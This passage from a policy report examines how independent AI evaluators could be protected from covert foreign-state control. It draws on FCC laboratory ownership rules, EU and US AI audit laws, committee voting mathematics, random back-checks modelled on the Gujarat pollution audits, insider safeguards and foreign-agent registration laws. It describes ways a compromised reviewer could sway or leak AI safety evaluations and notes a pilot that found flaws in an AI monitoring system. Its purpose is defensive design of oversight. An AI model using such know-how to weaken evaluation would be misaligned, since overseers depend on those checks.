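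CMMC is probably the best existing model for AI evaluation, because it applies to private inspectors who handle unclassified information. Its main weakness is that a company can report on the form only what it knows. If a ministry had paid Northmere through a friendly foundation, as the CIA paid the National Student Association, Northmere's director might honestly leave the ministry off the form.

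### The FCC's rule on test laboratories

Phones, computers and most other devices that emit radio signals need authorisation under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules before anyone can sell them in the United States. For many of these devices, a private laboratory does the testing, and a certification body reviews the results and decides whether to approve the device. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025), laboratories in China tested about 75% of certified devices.

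The commission adopted a rule in May 2025 that bars any laboratory, certification body or accreditation body in which a "prohibited entity" holds 10% or more of the shares or votes. Prohibited entities include companies on several US government lists and the governments of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Laboratories and these bodies must also report every holding of 5% or more, whoever owns it, and the commission publishes what they report.

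A body can fail the test even if no prohibited entity owns any of it. The commission also checks whether such an entity can set the body's budget, appoint its leaders or dismiss staff with access to sensitive technology. It counts a body as controlled if a prohibited entity provides most of its money. A Chinese ministry that paid 60% of Northmere's costs would therefore disqualify it, but one that paid 40% might not, unless it had some other power over Northmere.

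The rule is narrower than FOCI because it bars only owners that the US government already considers hostile. A fund belonging to any other state could buy a whole laboratory and would only have to report the purchase.

Compliance is cheap for most of the organisations involved. Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025) reports the FCC's estimate that each of 706 recognised bodies would need two hours of a lawyer's time and eight hours of administrative work. At the commission's hourly rates, that is $1,056 each, or about $746,000 a year in total. The estimate covers only the paperwork, not what manufacturers would lose if they could no longer use their usual laboratory.

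#### Industry's objections

The Telecommunications Industry Association wanted the FCC to begin by barring only laboratories wholly owned by companies on its main security list. The FCC replied that a certification body with 99.99% hostile ownership would then pass. TIC, another commenter, thought requiring laboratories to disclose their owners would be enough. The FCC rejected this because disclosure would not remove a dangerous laboratory and would leave officials to argue over each case.

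A2LA, an American accreditation body, pointed out that the technical experts whom accreditors send to inspect laboratories are not trained to trace shareholders. The commission accepted part of this objection. Laboratories must certify their own ownership, and an accreditor is responsible only for what it knew or should reasonably have known.

The strongest objection came from a Chinese industry group, the Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association. It argued that the old system had caused no security incidents and that laboratories do not modify the products they test. The commission cited no incident in reply and called its rule a proactive measure. The Justice Department had warned that a compromised laboratory could collect trade secrets or deliberately overlook a flaw, but this warning does not show that either has happened.

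Still, spying at a laboratory might never be discovered, because its engineers are allowed to examine an unreleased phone and could copy what they saw for a ministry. An AI evaluator has the same kind of legitimate access. This is a reason to check ownership in advance, but it doesn't explain why the limit should be 10% rather than 5% or 20%. The commission chose 10% largely because other American rules use it.

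#### From ownership to location

The commission began removing laboratories in September 2025. FDD (2025) reported that most of the first group answered directly to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. By the end of April 2026, the commission had withdrawn or refused recognition for 23 laboratories, according to the FCC (2026). *Federal Communications Commission (FCC) Proposal Would End Chinese Labs' Role* (tuzarapost, 2026), from a Substack newsletter and therefore a weaker source, put the number at 29 in October.

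These removals did not affect privately owned laboratories in China, which must also obey the Chinese government. In 2025 the commission considered a test based on which country's laws a laboratory must follow, but postponed it because it would cover many more organisations than the original proposal suggested.

The FCC's 2026 rules depend much more on location. *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) describes a faster review for certain new technologies tested by a laboratory in the United States or in a country with a reciprocal agreement. Laboratories and certification bodies must also disclose how many of their employees do this work and where. That disclosure could reveal that a laboratory with an American address has all its engineers in Shenzhen.

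On 29 October the commission went further and voted to exclude every laboratory in China. *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the vote was unanimous and that Chinese laboratories had tested more than 82% of newly approved devices in 2025. According to The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, the ban takes effect in December 2028 and applies to any country that denies American laboratories reciprocal treatment. The decision is therefore partly about trade and does not show that the commission found spying at the private laboratories.

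Replacing the Chinese laboratories will be hard. In 2024, laboratories in the United States and in countries with reciprocal recognition agreements tested about 16% of devices, according to the FCC. If the total number of devices stays the same, those laboratories will have to test about six times as many as they did in 2024.

A location rule for AI evaluators would exclude honest evaluators in countries without an agreement, though it might seem to have little downside today because many of the best-known evaluators are in the United States and Britain. It would also require trusting every allied government, which UNSCOM's experience in Iraq suggests can be a mistake.

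### What the AI laws test for

The EU's AI Act requires some high-risk systems to pass a check by a "notified body", an assessor that a member state has approved. These bodies must be "independent of the provider" whose system they assess, and of the provider's competitors. They must also be legal entities under a member state's law, but a company owned by a foreign state can meet that requirement by setting up a subsidiary there. The clause on competitors might exclude the subsidiary if the foreign state also owned a rival developer, but the independence clauses probably wouldn't exclude it if that state had no commercial interest in AI.

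The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the EU AI Office to serious risks from general-purpose models. Its members must be independent of AI providers, and they publish declarations of interests. They must also "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" in this work. "Anyone" includes foreign governments, so this clause is broader than the one for notified bodies. But its wording resembles Article 100 of the UN Charter, which did not stop Soviet officials at the UN from taking orders from Moscow.

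*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), describes the American state laws. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. Northmere could meet both conditions even if a foreign ministry owned it, as long as it took no money from developers.

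California's SB 813, from September 2026, lets a state agency designate independent verification organisations, which check AI systems against set requirements. Applicants must show "expertise, independence, and documented methods". The agency could read "independence" to include independence from foreign states, but does not have to. Developers do not have to use a designated organisation. AB 1405, a companion law, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Registration could help officials identify auditors, but does not by itself show who controls them.

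The White House accord's pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator does not specify whom the auditor must be independent of. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired a foreign-controlled auditor would face no legal penalty under it.

| Rule | Operative words | Independence from companies | Foreign control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | "independent of the provider" | Yes | Only indirectly, through commercial interests |
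| EU AI Act, scientific panel | "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone" | Yes | Instructions from any state |
| Illinois SB 315 | "financially independent" | Yes, financially | No |
| California SB 813 | "expertise, independence, and documented methods" | Yes | Depends on how the agency reads "independence" |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register | Registration alone does not ensure it | Registration alone does not test for it |
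| White House accord | "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Promised but undefined | Not specified |

Two federal proposals would have the Commerce Department, or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license the organisations that assess frontier developers. A licensing office could fairly easily add the questions from Standard Form 328. This would be harder for a state such as Illinois, which has no intelligence service to check the answers, but it could accept a federal review instead.

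### What the 2026 papers recommend

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence", but its proposed safeguards deal mostly with commercial influence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving to or from industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. The paper also describes a level of auditing strict enough to rule out serious deception by the developer, but that is a different problem from a foreign agent at the audit firm deceiving the developer and the public.

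Kalkar and colleagues propose more detailed financial rules. Evaluators would not take part in evaluating a company if they or their close relatives own shares in it. Verification organisations could not sell advice to the companies they check. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for the work.

The fund could also limit a foreign state's influence. A ministry that controlled Northmere could not be sure the fund would assign Northmere the model the ministry wanted to inspect or see pass, especially if assignments were random. But the ministry could keep paying Northmere for unrelated work, and the fund's administrator would become an attractive target, since one sympathetic official there could steer many assignments.

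The paper says that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are "harder to identify and contain". It leaves the latter two to further research, which is right where the conflict is a matter of opinion. An evaluator who thinks AI development should slow down may still test a model fairly, and the loyalty programme for Americans at the UN showed the harm that can result when officials judge people's beliefs.

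The paper's category of political conflicts is too broad to separate control by a foreign state from ideological bias. A state that owns shares in an evaluator, lends it money or pays its director usually leaves records. FOCI reviewers have looked for such records for decades without needing to know what a company's directors believe. An AI law could require the same disclosures before researchers work out how to deal with ideological bias. These disclosures would miss a ministry that left no financial trace, but they would make easy and obvious forms of control riskier.

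Disclosure would also create risks for honest organisations. A small evaluator might depend on a foreign charity for a third of its income and lose its licence because an official misunderstood the charity's links to its government. CMMC's approach is better than a fixed limit because a foreign tie leads to a review rather than automatic exclusion. The evaluator should also have a chance to replace the money before it loses its licence. A2LA asked the FCC to consider a similar chance for laboratories with a prohibited owner.

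### Who accredits the accreditor

A state that cannot own an evaluator may try to control the body that approves evaluators. Accreditation also gives little protection if the accreditor overlooks state control.

The FCC covered accreditation bodies in its rule because hostile owners might otherwise "simply move upstream". CMMC also reviews its accreditation body for FOCI. AI rules should cover accreditors too, and there is a case for reviewing them more strictly than individual evaluators. If one accreditor approves twenty evaluators, an agent working at the accreditor could help a front organisation qualify, delay an honest rival and see the security arrangements of all twenty.

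Most of these bodies do not exist yet for AI. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects the auditors of public companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. Kalkar and colleagues think the designating body could be private, partly to protect it from changes of government. They would bar it from carrying out evaluations, and they want a separate accreditor to check the organisations that certify individual evaluators.

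Each added layer of oversight needs its own overseer, and the final one is usually a government. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, for example, answers to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves its budget. This arrangement works reasonably well against a dishonest company or a foreign state, but less well when the overseeing government has its own reason to want a model to pass, perhaps because a national champion built it.

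Under international accreditation agreements, accreditation bodies in many countries accept one another's decisions. These agreements provide an outside check, but they can also give a foreign state influence over accreditation. ANAB, an American accreditor, told the FCC that some of its partners in these agreements are government organisations in listed foreign adversary countries, and asked whether this would count against it. The FCC answered that its rule covers ownership, direction and control, so it did not need to define the looser term "affiliation". An AI accreditor in a similar agreement could reserve the right to check a foreign evaluator's owners itself before accepting a partner's approval.

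If an AI accreditor published its funders, each applicant's owners and the reasons for each decision, outsiders could notice if it always approved evaluators with ties to one country. But some of those reasons would rest on secret intelligence, and an honest applicant rejected on those grounds might never learn what to correct.

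## Designs that still work when one member is compromised

Vetting and ownership rules will miss some agents. Even the sensitive polygraph in the National Research Council's example missed two in ten spies. An oversight body can arrange its work so that one compromised member, someone who secretly serves a state, can neither decide a verdict alone nor see every secret.

### Verdicts and secrets in a committee

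Suppose Northmere appoints five reviewers to decide by majority vote whether a model has passed its safety tests. Each has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, a rate set high to keep the arithmetic simple.

A state must compromise at least three of the five reviewers to control the verdict. There are ten ways to pick three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Adding the much smaller chances of four or five brings the total to about 0.9%. If one reviewer decided alone, the chance would be 10%.

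The state can steal a secret that all five reviewers can see by compromising just one of them. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

| Reviewers | Chance of a compromised majority | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 41% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 52% |
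| 9 | 0.1% | 61% |

Adding reviewers therefore protects the verdict and endangers the secrets.

The verdict is also less safe than the table suggests, because honest reviewers sometimes disagree. The computer scientists Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal members are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. This is less reassuring for AI evaluation, where an agent could push every close decision the same way. If four honest reviewers each have an independent 80% chance of judging a model correctly, they will split two against two about 15% of the time, and an agent serving as the fifth reviewer would decide those cases.

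Northmere could let only two of the five reviewers examine the model's raw outputs. Those two would write separate reports that leave out the working details of any jailbreak, and all five would vote on the reports. This would cut the chance that a compromised reviewer sees the raw outputs from 41% to 19%. The chance that a state controls the verdict would rise from about 0.9% to 1.6%, because two compromised examiners could agree on a false report and mislead three honest colleagues. Most evaluators should probably accept this tradeoff. If only one examiner is compromised, the two reports are likely to conflict, and the committee can order another test.

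### What a veto does

Some committees let any member block a decision. If all five reviewers had to approve a model, a state would have to compromise all five to get a dangerous one passed, and the chance of that is 1 in 100,000. But it could block a safe model by compromising just one reviewer.

| Votes needed to pass a model | Chance a state can force a pass | Chance a state can block a pass |
|---|---|---|
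| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The right voting rule depends on whether wrongly approving a model or wrongly blocking one would be worse. A body that licenses models for use in hospitals might reasonably require four votes. If the greater danger is a foreign state trying to delay a rival's developers, a simple majority is better.

A reviewer could have the power to delay a release instead of vetoing it. Any reviewer who gave written reasons could demand one more test, which other people would run, and the majority would then decide. A state's agent could use this power to delay a release by two weeks but could not stop it. The drawback is that an honest reviewer who is right when everyone else is wrong could not stop it either.

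### The Byzantine generals

These calculations assume that every reviewer receives the same information. A compromised chair could phone each reviewer separately and tell them different things.

Lamport and colleagues studied this problem to make computers reliable when some of their parts fail. In their version, a commanding general sends an order to his lieutenant generals, and some of them, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. When messages are unsigned, a traitor can say anything to anyone, and the group needs at least 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors. Four generals can therefore cope with one traitor, and seven with two.

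A group of three cannot cope with even one compromised member. Suppose a chair tells two reviewers, Ana and Ben, what verdict to record. Ana hears "pass" from the chair, but Ben says the chair told him "fail". Ana cannot tell whether Ben is lying or the chair told them different things. The chair may be honest, so she has to record a pass. But if the chair lied, Ben has the same problem in reverse and has to record a fail, so the two honest reviewers record opposite verdicts.

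A third reviewer, Cal, solves the problem. Each reviewer tells the other two what the chair said, then follows the majority of the three versions. If Ben lies about a "pass", Ana still has her own version and Cal's, which form a majority. If the chair lies, all three reviewers are honest and compare the same three versions, so they reach the same verdict.

The proof for larger groups builds on the case of three. If six people could cope with two traitors, three people could cope with one by each playing two of the six. Three people can't cope with one traitor, so six can't cope with two.

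Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit. If the chair sends Ana a signed "pass" and Ben a signed "fail", they can compare the two documents and see that the chair lied.

An AI committee should keep one signed record that every member can read, and should distrust a secretary who sends each member a different summary. Some committees can still work when a third or more of their members are traitors. If five reviewers vote openly on the same document, three honest ones who agree can outvote two traitors. The same five could tolerate only one traitor if they relied on unsigned private messages.

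The result also guarantees only that honest members will agree, not that their verdict will be correct. If the engineer who ran the tests falsified the data, five honest reviewers could follow the procedure perfectly and agree on the wrong verdict. Lamport and colleagues similarly warn that a faulty sensor can give every processor the same meaningless value. Their procedures don't protect secrecy either, because they require members to repeat to one another what they have heard.

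### When one employer or funder links the members

The 0.9% figure depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. Suppose three of the five work at the same institute, and a state has a 10% chance of controlling the institute and, through it, all three. Each reviewer is still compromised with a probability of 10%, but so is the majority. The risk to the verdict is more than ten times as high as before. (The chance that at least one reviewer is compromised falls to 27%, because the state now has three separate targets instead of five.)

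Adding reviewers from the same institute would not protect a committee from a state that controls the institute. A shared funder can also influence several reviewers at once, as can a government that issues their visas. A committee should therefore count how many separate employers and funders its reviewers have, as well as how many reviewers there are.

Finding independent reviewers is difficult in AI because few people are qualified. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold equity in the companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. Some evaluators also work with more than one developer. METR has a team inside Anthropic and is one of the four groups assessing OpenAI, where outside assessors may receive source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. There is no sign that any state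 has compromised METR. But a state that gained influence over the management of an evaluator in that position could affect reviews of two leading developers at once, even if the two teams never spoke to each other.

### Back-checks

A back-check is a second, independent measurement of a sample of cases that an evaluator has already reported on. It can expose false data that a committee would otherwise accept. If K of N results are false and a checker retests n of them at random,

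chance of finding at least one false result = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

Suppose 10 of Northmere's 100 results are false and a checker retests 20 at random. The first retest has a 90 in 100 chance of missing the false results. If it does, the second has an 89 in 99 chance, and so on. Multiplying all twenty chances gives about a 10% chance of missing every false result, so the checker has about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

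This assumes that a retest always detects a false result. AI models can answer the same question differently on different days, so a mismatch may not mean the original result was false, and a false result may go unnoticed. If each retest detected only 70% of the false results it covered, the chance of finding at least one would be about 79%. Saving the exact model version and the full transcripts of the original test would make retests more reliable.

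Back-checks are much less likely to catch a single false result. If only one of the 100 results is false, 20 random retests have a 20% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance would require 90 retests. An evaluator that flatters its clients will probably do so repeatedly, but a state that wants one model approved may need only one false result. Northmere should therefore have someone retest every result that could decide a release and a random sample of the rest. Its engineers should not know in advance which results are in the sample.

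### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for back-checks comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but their reports were still unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

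Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years. The researchers chose these plants' auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges rechecked 20% of the auditors' readings without notice. In the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

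Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but back-checks found that 59% did, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by the researchers' own research centre.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors.

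The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report by the same researchers, gives early results from a related test, in which roughly doubling the number of government inspections did not significantly reduce pollution. Accurate findings seem to change behaviour only when someone is likely to act on them, and most AI evaluators can only advise.

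Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with some back-checks.

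Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could choose who audited a plant. The researchers tentatively estimated that their version cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits.

#### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment tested commercial bias, not state pressure. The auditors wanted repeat business, so their reports changed when the plants stopped choosing and paying them. A bonus for accuracy would mean little to an engineer if a foreign government had threatened their family.

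Random assignment should help against a state too, and the common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose could use it. But it works best with many evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had 34 audit firms in its second year. If only three AI evaluators can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a state that controls one of them has a one in three chance of being assigned any given model. The state could also try to compromise whoever does the back-checks. Duflo and colleagues warn that even in Gujarat, back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

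AI developers still choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Brundage and colleagues want payment not to depend on an audit's result. This is sensible, but by the Gujarat researchers' argument it may not be enough if a developer unhappy with the result can hire another auditor the next year.

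### Safeguards a small evaluator could use

A log of who opened which file would help Northmere catch an engineer who copied test results for a foreign service. He would be exposed if he opened files on models he wasn't testing, but the log might show nothing unusual if he copied only his own work. Someone outside his team would have to read the log, and he must not be able to edit it. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. A security engineer who cost $300,000 a year would take up about 6% of the amount for one line.

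An evaluator can avoid some of this burden by working on the developer's equipment. In a pilot at OpenAI last summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. OpenAI staff or others accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI devices never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These conditions make bulk copying harder, but someone could still remember a weakness. The arrangement may also let the developer see which files interest its evaluators.

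A two-person rule requires a second employee to approve or watch a sensitive step, such as changing a recorded result or using the key to an unreleased model. If each employee has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, there is a 1% chance that both are. The main drawback is the extra staff time. If twenty engineers each spent a tenth of their week on such steps, the second person's hours would add up to two full-time jobs. Northmere could limit the rule to changing results, exporting data and switching off safeguards.

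Rotation moves staff between developers or subjects, so that an agent cannot control one company's reviews for years and a successor may notice what he left out. But it also exposes secrets to more people. If five people take turns on the same work over several years, the chance that at least one of them is compromised rises from 10% to 41%, as it does for a committee of five. Rotation also achieves little if each new auditor has the same reason to lie, as Gujarat's three-year limit showed. An evaluator with only two specialists in biological risk can hardly rotate them, but it could ask an outside specialist to repeat part of their work once a year.

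Published dissents make it harder for a captured director or majority to hide a bad result. A reviewer who disagrees with a verdict can add a page of reasons, which other evaluators can test. Printing a dissent costs almost nothing, but a lawyer may need to check each one for a developer's secrets. An agent could also use a dissent to cast doubt on a sound verdict, so dissents should identify evidence that others can check.

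A right to dissent is worth little if the developer can remove the dissent. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but evaluators had less freedom in the OpenAI pilot. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo's newer terms with OpenAI are better. Thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

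Staff also need a protected way to report a suspicious colleague, or pressure from their own director, to someone the director does not control, such as an outside lawyer or a designated board member. The rules for these reports have to be clear. According to CNBC, Mikita Balesni, one of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes his account of why it dismissed him. An evaluator could reduce such fears by stating in advance what staff may pass on, and to whom.

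A reporting channel will produce false alarms, particularly about foreign-born colleagues, and an agent could use it to accuse an honest rival. The person who receives a report should look for evidence, such as access logs, before restricting anyone's work. For a group of forty, the main expense would be a lawyer for a few days each year, and for longer whenever a serious report came in.

The same channel can protect someone a foreign service is trying to recruit. If Northmere's engineer has already accepted money for a harmless overview of cyber testing, he may hide the next, more worrying request because he fears losing his job. Northmere could promise not to dismiss anyone who promptly reports such an approach, even if they took a first payment in good faith. This promise would cost very little, so a small evaluator should probably make it before buying new security equipment.

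## Disclosure laws and their use against critics

An evaluator can protect staff who report an approach from a foreign service, but legislators and the public will rarely hear about the approach. Registration laws are meant to inform them by requiring anyone in the country who does political work for a foreign state to enter the arrangement on a public register. Once registered, they can continue the work. The Katzenbach rule, by contrast, restrained only the government that made it.

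A legislator who received a letter from Northmere's coalition could check the register to see whether a foreign ministry was behind it. Few secret agents will register, but prosecutors can then charge them with failing to do so, which may be easier to prove than spying. A government can also use such a law to shame or burden groups whose only foreign link is a grant.

### The American, British and Australian schemes

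The US Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) in 1938, mainly in response to Nazi propaganda. Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme began in December 2018, and Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme on 1 July 2025.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the work is for | Foreign governments, parties and companies, and most people abroad | Foreign governments and ruling parties | Foreign governments, political organisations, and companies or people tied to a government |
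| Link that triggers the duty | An order, request, direction or control | A direction | An arrangement, order, request or direction |
| Activity covered | Political work, publicity, fundraising and lobbying | Political influence; nearly any activity for Russia or Iran | Lobbying, publicity and payments meant to influence politics |
| Some exemptions | Diplomats, lawyers in court, private trade, academic work | Diplomats, lawyers, news publishers | Diplomats, legal advice, humanitarian aid |
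| Maximum prison term | Five years | Two years; five for Russia or Iran | Five years |

The word "request" makes the American law broad. In a 1982 case about an American group that raised money for Irish republicans, a federal appeals court described a request as somewhere between a command and a plea. British guidance treats a request as a direction if it is backed by payment or pressure, but does not count funding without instructions.

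If a foreign ministry paid half of Northmere's wages and asked for nothing in return, Northmere would probably not have to register in any of the three countries. If the ministry paid Northmere to lobby legislators against testing rules, Northmere would have to register in all three. The requirement is least clear if the ministry tells Northmere to drop a test of one model, because a private test is not obviously political. Britain's stricter tier would cover that instruction if it came from Russia or Iran, but ministers had not put China on the tier when the scheme opened. These laws therefore protect legislators from hidden lobbying better than they protect an evaluator's results.

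Enforcement has been weak. The US Justice Department brought only seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015, according to its inspector general. The department became more active after that. In 2018, Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included secret lobbying for Ukraine's government.

On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under FARA to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She applied the same limit to a related law against unregistered agents of foreign governments, which Yeo had broken with his sham consultancy. The department's FARA unit would concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. Secret lobbying like Manafort's would probably not lead to charges under this policy. Civil enforcement is also limited. A federal appeals court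 held in 2024 that the government cannot make someone register after the work for the foreign principal has ended, so an agent whom investigators find can avoid registering by stopping the work.

Australian officials had an early embarrassment in 2019, when they demanded documents from the organiser of a conservative conference in Sydney, held with an American campaign group, and suggested that Tony Abbott, a former prime minister, might need to register for speaking there. The organiser's association challenged the law, but the High Court upheld it in 2021 by five votes to two. In 2024 a parliamentary committee found significant flaws in the scheme, and prosecutors had apparently brought no cases under it by then. The British scheme is too new to have much record.

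### What registration misses

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, often a charity set up by a bank. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants. A grant recipient's records may name only the charity that holds the account, and American charities generally do not have to publish their donors' names. A foreign ministry could therefore fund Northmere's coalition by giving money to a friendly businessman with such an account, without appearing in any public document.

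FARA covers some intermediaries. Someone who acts at the request of a person financed mostly by a foreign principal may have to register, but officials have to discover the financing first.

Disclosure laws cover people who act at a foreign principal's request or direction, so a sympathiser who takes no instructions has nothing to register. If Beijing mostly cultivates relationships instead of giving orders, as Matthew Johnson told Congress, much of its influence falls outside these laws. A legislature could cover sympathisers only by dropping that requirement, and officials would then have to judge people by their opinions or their funding.

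### Russia, Hungary and Georgia

A 2012 Russian law required any organisation that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" to register as a "foreign agent" and label its publications. It applied regardless of the amount received or what the donor wanted. From 2014 the justice ministry could add a group to the register without its consent. Later amendments extended the law to media outlets and individuals, and since December 2022 officials have been able to list someone for being under "foreign influence" even if they received no foreign money.

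The environmental group Ecodefence and 72 other organisations challenged the law at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in June 2022 that Russia had violated their freedom of association. The court objected, among other things, that the law treated foreign money as proof of foreign control and gave groups no real chance to show that they were independent. In October 2024 the court also ruled against the expanded law. Russia had left the Council of Europe by then and ignored both judgments.

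Hungary's milder 2017 law required groups that received more than about €20,000 a year from abroad to register as "organisations supported from abroad" and give details of their donors. In June 2020 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a government may want transparency about such money, but found that Hungary had treated all foreign funding above the limit as suspect. It ruled that the law broke EU rules on the free movement of capital and violated rights to privacy and association. Hungary repealed the law in 2021.

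Georgia's 2024 law applied to non-profits and media outlets that received more than 20% of their income from abroad, and called them organisations "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". A fixed threshold like this can cover independent groups and miss ones that a foreign state controls. An election monitor with 30% of its budget from European foundations would have to register, while a group that got 15% from a Russian ministry and took orders from it would not.

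In April 2025 Georgia's parliament passed a second law, which its supporters presented as a translation of FARA. Violations carry up to five years in prison. Later that month parliament required government approval for foreign grants. The copied law is awkward for American critics of Georgia because FARA itself covers requests from almost any foreigner, including a private charity. American groups have relied on prosecutors and courts to apply it narrowly. Georgian groups have less reason to expect restraint from a government that had just tried to label them servants of foreign powers.

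The trigger for registration matters most, but other safeguards are also needed. A safer law would require a group to register only if it acts under the direction of a foreign state or someone acting for that state. Money from ordinary foreign donors would not trigger it. The law would define political activity narrowly enough to exclude publishing research. The register would use a neutral description, since "foreign agent" suggests a spy in Russian. Registration would carry no further penalty. Russia bars registered agents from teaching children and standing for office, which does nothing to inform readers about funding. A group would also be able to challenge its listing in an independent court before any fine or label takes effect.

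### The subpoenas to Singham-funded groups

A legislature can also demand records directly. The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes American tax law, first asked The People's Forum, a New York activist centre, for documents in September 2025. It asked BreakThrough News and Tricontinental the following February. All three groups, which have received money from Neville Roy Singham, refused. The committee's chairman, Jason Smith, issued subpoenas on 21 July 2026. *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that Smith was also one of the two chairmen who asked for a tax investigation over data-centre opposition that September.

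In letters sent with the subpoenas, the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) alleged that Singham's donor-advised fund gave more than $22 million to The People's Forum and more than $16 million to Tricontinental between 2017 and 2022. BreakThrough News received $1,098,000 in 2022 and 2023. According to the committee, the money also passed through shell companies until Goldman Sachs closed the fund in early 2024. Representative Darin LaHood, quoted by Zhang in The Epoch Times, said intermediaries had removed the donor's name "three or four times" before the money arrived.

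The House Ways and Means Committee took these figures from Fox News, and its own letters are not fully consistent. In May it told BreakThrough News that the outlet had received $540,000 through the Goldman Sachs charity since 2020, about half of the July figure for two of those years. It also listed just over $1 million from another fund that it linked to Singham. The committee did not explain the difference in its July letter.

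The larger problem is that the committee's letters trace the money to Singham but not to the Chinese government. He sold his software company for about $785 million in 2017, according to *Două ONG-uri asociate miliardarului marxist Singham sfidează Congresul SUA* (Vlădescu, 2026), so he could have made these gifts from his own fortune. The committee calls the money "foreign-linked" because he lives in Shanghai and has ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The People's Forum had publicly acknowledged his support by 2021.

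Some of the documents the committee wants could help answer the question of control. It asked for messages about each group's finances and governance exchanged with Singham or with foreign governments and parties. But it also asked the groups to identify every foreign donor who had given more than $5,000 since 2017, directly or indirectly, which would include people with no connection to Singham or China.

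#### The First Amendment objections

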